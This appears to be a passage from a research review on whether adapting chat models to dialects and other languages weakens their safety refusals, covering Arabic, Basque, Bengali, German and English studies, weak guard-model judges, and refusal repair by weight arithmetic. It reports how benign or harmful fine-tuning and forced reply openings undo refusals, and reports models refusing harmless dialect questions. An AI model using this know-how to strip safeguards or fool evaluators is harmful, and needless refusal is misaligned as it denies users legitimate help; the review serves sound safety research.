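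Dialect Shift is the score in a dialect minus the score in MSA. Karnak scored 26.6% in Lebanese Arabic and 21.5% in MSA, so its Dialect Shift is

26.6 − 21.5 = +5.1 percentage points

with a 95% interval of 1.6 points either way. A positive shift means that the model is less safe in the dialect. This is the transfer gap defined above, averaged over kinds of harm.

| Model | MSA | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Average shift |
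|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.9 | +1.5 |
| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 | +3.9 |

Most of the models' safety behaviour in MSA transfers to the dialects. Karnak got worse in every dialect, but the bigger problem is that it already gave harmful or controversial answers to about a fifth of the prompts in MSA. Fanar's increases in such answers were smaller, and only those in Saudi and Lebanese Arabic remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. ALLaM was significantly safer in Saudi and Egyptian Arabic than in MSA, and its average change across dialects could be due to chance. For someone choosing a starting model, the differences between models matter much more than the differences between dialects.

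A dialect's distance from MSA doesn't predict these results well. Moroccan is the most distant of the five by most accounts, but both Karnak and Fanar did worst in Lebanese. Of the 1,440 replies that human annotators examined, 1,418 were in MSA. The models may process a dialect prompt much like a slightly odd MSA prompt, which would explain why so many refusals carry over to the dialects.

Some large changes in individual categories are not visible in the averages. On chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, Karnak's rate rose from 42.9% in MSA to 59.3% in Lebanese, while ALLaM's fell from 19.5% to 7.4% in Egyptian. ALLaM's only increase in the table, in Moroccan, comes from intellectual property, where its rate rose from 22.9% to 40.4%. That category has only 166 prompts, and without it ALLaM would be slightly safer in Moroccan than in MSA. Helping with copyright violations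 is much less worrying than helping with weapons, but both count equally in the average.

The team also tested Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model. It was much safer than the Arabic models but had a larger relative gap between MSA and the dialects. Its average over kinds of harm rose from 1.3% in MSA to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. Much of this increase again came from intellectual property, which rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. A model with a very low score in the standard variety may therefore still have a higher one in a dialect.

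SalamahBench has no harmless prompts, and its developers deliberately removed them from one of its sources. Qwen3Guard classified 80% of ALLaM's responses as refusals, compared with 58% of Karnak's. ALLaM may be better at recognising harm, or it may refuse more prompts of every kind. Distinguishing between these explanations requires harmless prompts, so a team would need to add some to the benchmark before using it to measure how adaptation changes a model.

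### The judge can change the result

Each model gives nearly 50,000 replies, too many for researchers to read, so they use guard models to label the replies as safe or unsafe. Abdelnasser and colleagues ran three guard models on the same replies and compared their labels with human ones. The table gives the violation rates over all prompts, not averaged by kind of harm, and the share of unsafe replies each guard model caught in the human-labelled sample.

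| Judge | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 | Unsafe replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, including controversial replies | 4.4 | 9.2 | 19.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, unsafe replies only | 1.5 | 4.2 | 9.1 | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 23.4 |
| PolyGuard | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Majority vote of the three | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 28.5 |

PolyGuard, which missed more than nine in ten unsafe replies, made Karnak look like the safest model. The majority vote of the three judges wasn't much better, because the two weak judges could outvote the good one. A team that used PolyGuard to test a model before and after adaptation could easily report that safety had survived when it hadn't.

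Qwen3Guard is much better, but it also raises false alarms. Humans labelled 610 of the 1,440 sampled replies unsafe. Qwen3Guard caught about 543 of these and labelled 1,220 replies correctly overall, so it must have flagged about 153 safe replies, or about 22% of all the replies it flagged. The two human annotators initially agreed on the safety label for 86% of replies, and a third person settled the rest.

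Counting refusals is even less reliable, since Qwen3Guard correctly identified whether a reply was a refusal only 72.6% of the time. So the refusal counts for ALLaM and Karnak are weaker evidence, and human labels are especially important for the before-and-after test, which has to separate refusals from useless answers.

Alali and Issam adapted the chat version of Jais 2 8B to three Arabic dialects. Before any such adaptation, the model's measured violation rate on SalamahBench's MSA prompts depended heavily on the judge. PolyGuard put it at 8.8% and Qwen3Guard at 24.3%. Both judges rated the model the least safe of the three that SalamahBench tested only in MSA.

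The model's developers did work on Arabic safety. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes how they collected offensive Arabic text from 30 existing datasets and turned it into training examples. Each example pairs a question about whether a text is offensive with an answer and explanation in MSA. The team cleaned the data and dropped texts where the output of the model used to write the explanations contradicted the existing label, which left 136,393 examples. Training on these should help Jais 2 recognise insults and hate speech, but it doesn't directly teach it to refuse a request for a weapon. The team also generated safety examples covering 30 types of risk, including politically and culturally sensitive topics.

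Automatic judges could also make an adapted model look safer than it is. Adapted models such as Atlas-Chat reply in Darija, but only 22 replies in the human-labelled sample were in a dialect, so we know little about how well guard models judge dialect answers. If a guard misses a larger share of harmful answers in Darija than in MSA, the measured violation rate could fall after adaptation even if the model has become less safe. The most reliable check is to have dialect speakers label a sample of replies from the original and adapted models without knowing which model wrote each one.

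### Prompts written by native speakers

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation by asking native speakers to write their own prompts. The dataset has 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in MSA and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. The wording should be more natural than in SalamahBench, but the same request doesn't appear in every variety, so differences in results between dialects may come from differences in topic.

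Most of the paper is about classifying prompts. The best classifier, which the team trained on this dataset, had a macro-F1 of 0.96 at separating safe from unsafe prompts in Egyptian and 0.85 in Moroccan. This supports the worry about guard models and Darija, although the classifier was judging prompts rather than answers.

For a smaller test, the team gave seven models 500 prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label the replies. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

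| Model | Unsafe replies out of 500 | Unsafe rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 3.1 |
| Fanar 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 1.1 |

These rates look reassuring, but they are probably too low. A human relabelled 242 of the replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

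κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

0.44 ≈ (0.777 − 0.602) / (1 − 0.602)

GPT-5.2 and the human would have agreed on about 60% of the replies by chance. They disagreed on 54 of the 242, and Zaghouani and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 tended to miss unsafe replies rather than flag safe ones. If more than half of the disagreements were missed unsafe replies, GPT-5.2 missed unsafe content in at least 28 of the 242 replies, or over 11%. It had flagged only 60 of all 3,500 replies, or 1.7%, so the true rate of unsafe replies could be several times higher than the published one. But the team doesn't say how it chose the 242 replies, and if it deliberately picked difficult cases, the error rate across all 3,500 would be lower.

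The results also aren't purely about dialects. MSA makes up 48% of the dataset, and the team sampled by dialect and kind of harm, so a large part of the 500 prompts was probably in MSA. We can't use the paper to calculate a transfer gap because it doesn't give unsafe rates for each dialect.

Fanar 2 appears in both benchmarks, with an unsafe rate of 1.0% here and 9.2% in SalamahBench, or 4.2% without controversial replies. The benchmarks use different prompts and judges, so the gap doesn't mean either rate is wrong. But a team can't compare a starting model's score on one benchmark with an adapted model's score on another.

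### Telling erosion from chance

Even with a perfect judge, 500 prompts leave a lot of uncertainty. The intervals in the table use a standard formula, the Wilson interval. For a measured rate p, n prompts and z = 1.96, it gives

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For GPT-4o-mini, p is 23/500 = 0.046. The formula gives 0.049 ± 0.019, or about 3.1% to 6.8%. This range accounts only for chance in which prompts the team used, not for errors by the judge.

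Suppose a model gives 23 harmful answers before dialect training and 35 afterwards, an increase from 4.6% to 7.0%. The intervals for the two rates overlap, but McNemar's test allows a stronger comparison because the model answered the same prompts both times. The test ignores prompts with the same outcome before and after, and checks whether the rest changed in one direction more often than expected by chance.

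If 15 answers became harmful and 3 became safe, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is under 1%. If 27 became harmful and 15 became safe, the net increase in harmful answers is still 12, but the probability is about 9%, above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. Teams should therefore publish the result for each prompt, not only the total.

Abdelnasser and colleagues use this test to compare MSA with each dialect. They don't interpret results where fewer than six prompts changed, because even five changes in the same direction would arise by chance 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Several alarming changes in small categories fall below this threshold. For example, ALLaM's violation rate on suicide and self-harm doubled from 3.6% in MSA to 7.3% in Syrian Arabic, but only four answers changed.

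Training is another source of random variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two sets of harmless English instructions. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. That nine-point difference is larger than any average Dialect Shift for the three Arabic models.

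Testing the same model again can also give a different result. Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When Fraser and colleagues tested one model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the scores varied, generally more after fine-tuning than before. A higher temperature also raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Setting the temperature to zero, as in SalamahBench, removes most of this randomness, but people don't usually run chat models that way.

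The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. If the team used the base versions, the results provide little evidence of how far fine-tuning removes trained refusal behaviour, though they still show that safety scores are unstable.

A team that claims its training method preserves refusals needs several runs with different seeds, because a single good result may be luck. Most LoRA projects could manage three or five runs, and Khan, Khoury and Kosseim already did three for each of their Québec French models. If a team only wants to know whether its own adapted model is safe to release, it can test that one model, whatever the seed.

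### Unequal treatment of dialect speakers

A model can refuse every harmful request in Bavarian and still treat Bavarians unfairly. For example, it might recommend them for worse jobs because of how they write. None of the tests above would detect this, because asking for a job recommendation is harmless.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models for bias against dialect speakers. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated the 350 texts into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The models then compared two imaginary writers, one using the dialect and the other standard German. In another version of the test, the prompt gave no sample text and only said which writer used a dialect.

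The team chose six traits that earlier research had found people associate with German dialect speakers: uneducated, rural, careless, closed-minded, quick-tempered and friendly. In an association task, the model had to assign adjectives such as "illiterate" or "scholarly" to one of the two writers. The bias score for this trait is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean uneducated) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean educated) − 1

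If the model gives the dialect writer four "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and gives the standard writer the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means the model follows the stereotype every time, and −1 means it always does the opposite.

In a decision task, the model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then made a choice about them, such as which one should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit a stall hiring farmworkers. Each stereotypical choice scores +1 and each opposite choice −1, so 75 stereotypical choices out of 100 give an average of 0.5.

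All ten models showed significant bias against dialect speakers in both tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, linked dialect writers with being uneducated and consistently gave them the jobs that need less education. In the association task, the models described dialect speakers as unfriendly, reversing the one positive stereotype. Naming the dialect caused more bias than showing a text written in it. This surprised Bui and colleagues, because earlier studies had found that models show little bias when a prompt states a person's background openly.

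The tasks probably exaggerate how often such bias would affect a real user. The model always had to divide the jobs or adjectives between two people based only on how they wrote, while a careful person might refuse to choose. The sample texts are also unusual, since few people write encyclopedia articles in dialect. But employers already use chat models to compare applicants, and even a slight preference for one group, applied consistently, could harm many people, since more than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect.

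Dialect adaptation could reduce this bias or make it worse. A model trained on more good writing in a dialect might stop associating it with a lack of education, but it could also pick up new stereotypes from forum posts and comment sections. One of the ten models, Leo-HessianAI 70B, is a version of Llama 2 specialised in German, and it was biased too. None of the ten had received further training for a particular dialect, so the study doesn't show what such training would do. The same paired texts would be useful in a test that compares models before and after adaptation.

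## What happened to safety where models were tested before and after adaptation?

In the clearest before-and-after test, the chat version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 2% of harmful English questions before fine-tuning, and to between 8% and 36% after fine-tuning on harmless data in Chinese, Hindi or English. In a later study of Basque, a small model gave more harmful answers after adaptation, while a large one gave fewer. Both studies concern separate languages rather than dialects. The closest test on dialects involved a Bengali farming assistant, which almost never refused requests in standard Bengali or five regional varieties, but its developers didn't test the model they started from.

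### Llama 2 after Chinese, Hindi and English training

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) fine-tuned the 7B chat version of Llama 2 on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions with answers. They trained one version on Chinese and another on Hindi, each with about 50,000 examples in that language and 50,000 in English to preserve the model's English. They trained a third version on English alone, and two more on programming and school mathematics.

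They then asked each model 550 harmful questions in English, 50 in each of 11 categories such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives violation rates in percent. The "repaired" columns show the effect of a correction to the weights, which the next part explains. Before any of this training, the rate was 2.2%.

| Training data | LoRA | LoRA, repaired | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, repaired |
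|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English | 36.0 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Hindi and English | 21.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| English | 33.2 | 13.5 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| Programming | 46.4 | 20.9 | 27.0 | 3.9 |
| School mathematics | 31.1 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 1.8 |

The English row matters most for dialects. Llama 2 was far better at English than at any other language, yet further training on English instructions raised its violation rate to about a third. So a model can lose refusals even when the training material is familiar. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models also gave more harmful answers after training on mathematics, code or film-review sentiment.

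LoRA didn't preserve the refusals either. It did worse than full fine-tuning in four of the five rows and about the same in the English row. But Bhardwaj and colleagues mostly used their software's default settings, so this isn't a careful comparison of the two methods.

The Hindi model lost the least safety of the three language models. Perhaps training in a language in which Llama 2 had little ability disturbed its English refusals less. But the Hindi examples came from a cleaned version of Alpaca that another group had published, so the difference may be due to the data. None of the harmful questions were in Hindi, so we don't know how the model would have responded to harmful requests in that language.

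The team did translate the questions into Chinese and Vietnamese, and a proficient speaker of each corrected the translations. These are the violation rates for the LoRA versions:

| Language of the questions | Before training | After Chinese and English training | After English training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2 | 36.0 | 33.2 |
| Chinese | 15.3 | 55.7 | 54.6 |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 |

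The starting model already refused less reliably in Chinese and Vietnamese than in English, which suggests that its safety tuning had not fully transferred to those languages. Fine-tuning then raised the rate of unsafe responses by 31 to 44 points in every language tested, including Vietnamese, which was in neither training set. Training on English alone reduced safety in Chinese as much as training on data that included Chinese. The loss seems to come from fine-tuning in any language and to affect every language the model can use.

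These numbers might overstate the harm to an ordinary user. Llama 2's chat models had a reputation for refusing harmless questions, and a model that starts out refusing almost everything can show a large drop in refusals. The evaluation had no harmless prompts, so it didn't measure whether the trained models also became less over-cautious.

### Putting the refusals back by weight arithmetic

The repair in the first table is a method called RESTA. It resembles the chat vector, but tries to isolate safety from the rest of what chat training teaches:

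θ(repaired) = θ(tuned) + γ [θ(chat) − θ(unsafe)]

Here θ(tuned) is the model after fine-tuning, θ(chat) is the original chat model, and θ(unsafe) is a copy of the chat model that no longer refuses harmful requests but is otherwise about as helpful. The difference in the bracket is the safety vector, and γ sets how much of it to add. Suppose a weight is 0.62 in the chat model, 0.58 in the unsafe copy and 0.65 in the tuned model. With γ at 0.5, the setting Bhardwaj and colleagues used throughout, the repaired weight is 0.65 + 0.5 × (0.62 − 0.58) = 0.67.

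On the English questions, this removed more than half of the harmful answers in every row, and worked better after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. The models kept nearly all their new skills. With LoRA, the Chinese model's score on a common-sense test in Chinese fell from 65.0 to 64.2, and the Hindi model's score on a reasoning test in Hindi fell from 41.5 to 40.6. Raising γ to around 1 brought the Chinese model's safety close to its original level, with little further loss of skill.

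The test is somewhat too easy, because the team made the unsafe copy using 100 of the same 550 questions. On a fairer test of 200 harmful requests from another collection, the Chinese LoRA model's violation rate fell from 41.4% to 18.2%. The original chat model's rate was 1.5%, so the repaired model still gave harmful answers about twelve times as often.

The repair was also less complete outside English. On the Chinese questions, it lowered the Chinese LoRA model's rate from 55.7% to 38.9%, compared with 15.3% for the original model. The published repaired rates for Vietnamese after LoRA and for Chinese after full fine-tuning are identical to two decimal places, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

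Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, studied the same kinds of task, including instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. They argue that a safety vector is limited by the quality of the unsafe examples used to make it. Their alternative uses public data on safe and unsafe answers to learn which parts of a fine-tuning update affect safety, then filters the update before adding it to the original, safe model. They report that this preserves safety without a notable loss of skill.

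### Basque: a test of whether safety behaviour carries over

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) adapted newer models to Basque, which isn't related to any other living language. They trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text mixed with a million English instructions. Each model wrote its own instructions, both the user's request and the answer, so this part of the training resembles replay of the model's existing behaviour. The instructions contained about a tenth as many tokens as the Basque text.

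The project didn't include any safety training. The team expected a model built on a finished chat model to keep the chat model's safety behaviour and, unlike most adaptation projects, tested whether it did. They wrote 50 Basque prompts about self-harm, drugs, child exploitation, terrorism and explicit content, including some that were clearly unsafe and some that only looked unsafe. They translated the prompts into English and had three people label the models' answers.

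| Model | Violations, Basque | Violations, English | False refusals, Basque | False refusals, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B chat model, before | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8B chat model, after | 24 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 8B base model, after the same training | 44 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 70B chat model, before | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 70B chat model, after | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Every reported rate is a multiple of 4%, so the test probably used 25 unsafe and 25 safe prompts, and one answer would change a rate by 4 points. If so, the 8B model's rise from 8% to 24% in Basque means it gave six harmful answers instead of two.

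That is too few to rule out chance. Even if four answers became harmful and none became safe, McNemar's test gives a 12.5% probability of a change at least that large by chance. For the English rise, from one harmful answer to four, the probability is at least 25%. The 70B model's improvement in Basque, from five harmful answers to one, is no more certain than the 8B model's decline. At each model size, the number of harmful answers moved in the same direction in both languages, but the English prompts are translations of the Basque ones, so the two results aren't independent evidence.

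Sainz and colleagues attribute the 8B model's low starting rate in Basque to poor comprehension. It often gave incoherent answers, which were safe for the same reason as Qwen's broken Hausa. Part of the rise to 24% may therefore come from better Basque rather than fewer refusals. But this can't explain the rise in English, which the model already understood well before the training, so that rise, if it is real, is erosion of the model's safety tuning.

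The 70B model understood more Basque before adaptation. At that stage, it gave harmful answers 20% of the time in Basque and 8% in English, which looks like a mild case of non-transfer. After adaptation, it gave one harmful answer in each language. Learning more Basque may have helped the model recognise harmful requests it had previously misread, so that refusals learned in English began to apply. That would be very good news for dialect projects, but the evidence is a difference of only four answers in Basque.

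The team concludes that much of the chat model's safety behaviour carried over in both languages. The 70B results fit this conclusion well. The 8B results support it mainly when the adapted chat model is compared with a version built from the base model, which had the same training but no earlier safety tuning. In Basque, the version built from the base model gave eleven harmful answers and the one built from the chat model gave six. In English, they differed by only one answer, so most of the chat model's advantage there was gone.

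Social bias scores, by contrast, barely changed, so a team that measured only bias would have concluded that adaptation had not affected safety. On a multiple-choice test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes, the 8B chat model scored 71.0 in Basque before adaptation and 70.8 afterwards, and its English score also changed by less than a point.

Seeing no false refusals in 25 prompts is weak evidence that they are rare, because the 95% interval for the rate still runs from 0% to 13%. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a Llama chat model wrongly refused 22.0% of harmless Basque prompts, each closely matched to a harmful one, compared with 7.1% of the Arabic ones. If the true rate on the Basque team's prompts had been 22%, the team would have seen no refusals only about once in 500 attempts, so its safe prompts were probably much easier than the matched ones.

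We also don't know how much the English instructions helped preserve safety, because the team ran the safety test only on the version trained with them. In another version of the 8B chat model, trained only on Basque text, the score on English school mathematics fell from 87.2 to 68.4. With the English instructions, it fell only to 81.2. If refusals degrade as mathematics scores did, training on Basque text alone would have weakened them more.

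### A Bengali model that always answered

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) presents a farming assistant and a large set of questions for it, both built from Bangladeshi government publications. The questions come in standard Bengali and five regional varieties: Sylheti, Chittagonian, Noakhailli, Rangpuri and Barishal. A model generated the wording, so the dialect is partly artificial, but chemical names, doses and numbers stay the same in every variety. The reference answers are in standard Bengali, so the questions test whether a model understands dialect.

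The set includes questions that a careful adviser shouldn't simply answer. Some call for a refusal, such as when a farmer asks for medical or financial advice, or which pesticide to use on an unidentified pest. Others call for a follow-up question, such as which crop has the yellow leaves. The team used LoRA to train Google's Gemma-4-E4B for one pass over data that always supplied an answer, then tested it on 323 of these questions. The table compares the trained model with five models that had no such training.

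| Model | Appropriate refusals, 51 questions (%) | Appropriate follow-up questions, 272 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 17.6 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| KrishokChat-4B | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The trained model behaved as intended on one question out of 323. It refused one of the 53 questions in Sylheti and none of the 51 in standard Bengali, 49 in Chittagonian, 53 in Noakhailli, 69 in Rangpuri or 48 in Barishal. Reza and colleagues rightly call the Sylheti refusal anecdotal. Only 51 of the 323 questions called for a refusal, or about eight per variety, and because the model answered nearly every question, its results can't show a difference between dialects.

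The obvious explanation is that the model learned always to answer because every question in its training data had an answer. A second pass of training left the rate unchanged at one in 323, so the team didn't just stop too early or too late. However, they didn't vary the share of refusals in the training data, so they call the analysis exploratory and the result "an observed pattern, not a diagnosed cause". Their collection has 3,216 refusal examples and 16,896 follow-up questions, so somebody could run that experiment without writing new data.

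The largest gap in the evidence is that the team never tested Gemma-4-E4B before training it. The closest comparison is the larger Gemma-4-26B, which refused 15 of the 51 questions, but a smaller model might have refused fewer. It's also unclear whether they started with a chat model. They give the larger model's full name, including the "IT" that marks a chat version, but not the smaller model's. If they used the base version, it may have had few trained refusals to lose.

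These refusals are also unusual, because most chat models would suggest a pesticide for an unnamed pest. Even the best of the five refused less than 40% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models handle requests for bomb recipes. Always answering is still dangerous on a farm. On questions about treating crops, where answers count as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit are exact, the trained model was right 35.6% of the time, and it gave unsupported chemical advice 9.0% of the time.

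### Comparing the routes

All of these before-and-after results come from training a finished chat model directly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, also reports that even harmless training in an unfamiliar language can weaken a model's safety behaviour. But the effect varies widely. Llama 2's violation rate in English rose by 34 points after training on Chinese and English with LoRA. After Basque training, the rate rose by 12 points in the 8B Llama 3.1 and fell by 4 points in the 70B version.

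One plausible reason for the gap is the source of the training answers. The Basque team's English instructions were in the model's own words, so training on them should have changed its behaviour little, while Alpaca's answers came from elsewhere. But the two studies also used different generations of Llama, different amounts of text and different harmful prompts, and any of these could explain much of the gap.

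The Basque experiment offers the only close comparison for adaptation that starts from a base model. The base version did worse than the chat version in both languages, but it still avoided a harmful answer to 14 of the 25 unsafe prompts in Basque and 20 in English, although nobody had deliberately given it safety examples. It may have learned some caution from the training answers that Llama wrote. If so, a team that generates instructions with a safety-tuned model might get a few refusals without trying, though hardly enough to rely on.

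The chat vector has not been tested in this way, since neither the Chinese experiments nor ElChat compared refusals before and after adaptation. Researchers could use the Basque prompts to compare it with direct training with very little work.

Suitable prompts are becoming easier to find for other languages too. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) has 5,717 prompts written in Kazakh in the style of children and teenagers, each with an English translation. GPT-4o, which had not been adapted, refused 28.2% of them, and the rate ranged from 5.5% to 53.8% across categories. These refusal rates don't show how often the model answered unsafely, because a kind and sensible answer to a worried teenager may be better than a refusal. They also cover only one model. But a team training a Kazakh model could test it on the same prompts, in both languages, before and after adaptation.

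### What carries over to a close dialect?

SalamahBench showed that most refusals in Modern Standard Arabic carry over to dialects such as Egyptian before any adaptation. Incoherent answers should also be rarer in Egyptian than in Basque, so a higher violation rate in Egyptian after training would most likely mean that the model now answers some requests it used to refuse.

Being close to a known language may not protect those refusals, however. In the most extreme case, Llama 2 was trained further on English, which it already knew, and this was as harmful as training it on Chinese and English together. Closeness does seem to help protect general knowledge. In the Llama 2 experiments on forgetting, training on mathematical web pages, which contain a lot of ordinary English, did less damage than training on code. A team adapting a model to a dialect could therefore see excellent scores on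 standard-language benchmarks even if the model had lost many of its refusals.

Since the damage spread to languages outside the training data, a team adapting a model to Darija could, as a simple first check, run an established set of harmful prompts before and after training in English or MSA, where judges are more reliable. A clear rise in harmful answers would be reason enough to stop and look for the cause. No rise would be less informative, because a model could keep refusing in English and still answer harmful requests in Darija.

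There is one small before-and-after result for a dialect of English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge people by their tweets, written in either African American English or standard American English. The model often refused on the grounds that it shouldn't profile individuals. When shown one tweet at a time, it refused 42% of the prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. When shown tweets in pairs, it refused 11% of both. After fine-tuning meant to make its judgements fairer, it refused only 5.5% and 2.9%.

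Refusals fell by at least half in both varieties, from either starting point, as a side effect of training with a good purpose. The experiment wasn't dialect adaptation, though, and declining to judge a stranger's character is very different from declining to help with a crime. It's also debatable whether the change was for the worse, since the researchers wanted the model to give fair judgements rather than none.

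Models can also refuse harmless questions about a dialect. *Mizan* (2026) tested a range of models on Iraqi Arabic, and Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi expressions, such as *khosh* ("good"). It refused none of the questions in MSA, and no other model refused any in either variety. The refusals contained no text and carried a label for cyberattacks, so a separate filter may have blocked the questions before the model could answer. Nobody had adapted this model to Iraqi Arabic, but the case shows why the harmless prompts in a before-and-after test should include ordinary dialect words as well as wording that sounds dangerous. If adaptation taught a model what *khosh* means, refusals like these might disappear, and anyone who only counted refusals would mistake that for a loss of safety.

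## Why can harmless training in a dialect weaken refusals?

Safety tuning seems to work largely by changing how a chat model begins its answers, and almost any further training can change those beginnings again. This is probably the best explanation of why Llama 2 gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary Chinese, Hindi or English instructions. But it explains only how a model loses refusals it already had. A model may also refuse a request in English but answer it in an unfamiliar form, and the evidence points to a different cause for that.

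### The 2023 finding and later tests

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that people could accidentally weaken a chat model's refusals by training it on Alpaca and similar sets of everyday instructions. Training on about 100 harmful examples was also enough to undo much of a model's safety tuning. Later researchers treat the effect of harmless training as established. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) starts from it and adds that the choice of harmless examples matters.

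Two later papers measured the effect on HEx-PHI, a set of roughly 300 harmful instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 1.1. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* built its own chat models from the Llama 2 base models, using 7,774 safety examples, and then fine-tuned those. The table gives violation rates in percent.

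| Starting model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version | Summaries of chat messages | 1.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version | Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version | School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, Google's chat version | Summaries of chat messages | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, Google's chat version | Database queries | 1.8 | 2.8 |
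| Gemma 1.1 7B, Google's chat version | School mathematics | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, rebuilt chat version | Alpaca | 3.3 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, rebuilt chat version | Summaries of chat messages | 3.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, rebuilt chat version | Alpaca | 9.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, rebuilt chat version | Summaries of chat messages | 9.0 | 53.3 |

The two teams used different judges, so the rows for the rebuilt models aren't directly comparable with the others. Even so, the rebuilt 7B model rose to 32.3% after training on Alpaca, close to the figure of about 33% that Bhardwaj and colleagues found when they trained Meta's own version on English Alpaca.

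Gemma's refusals hardly changed, but that may be because Qi and colleagues trained it at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama. Its refusals weren't especially robust in general, since 100 harmful examples at the same low rate raised its violation rate to 81.6%. The result is therefore only weak reassurance for the Darija and Egyptian projects, which both built on later Gemma models.

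The type of data doesn't determine the amount of damage either. Training on school mathematics did almost no damage here, but it did much more in experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, especially with LoRA. A dialect team therefore can't infer from another project's result that its own harmless data will be safe.

### The first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues argue that safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, rather than making every part of a harmful answer unlikely. They call this shallow safety alignment. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, for example, began 96.1% of its replies to harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

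Once a reply has begun with a refusal, even a model without safety tuning usually continues refusing. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Similarly, when a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the safety-tuned chat models continued it more than half the time.

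The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

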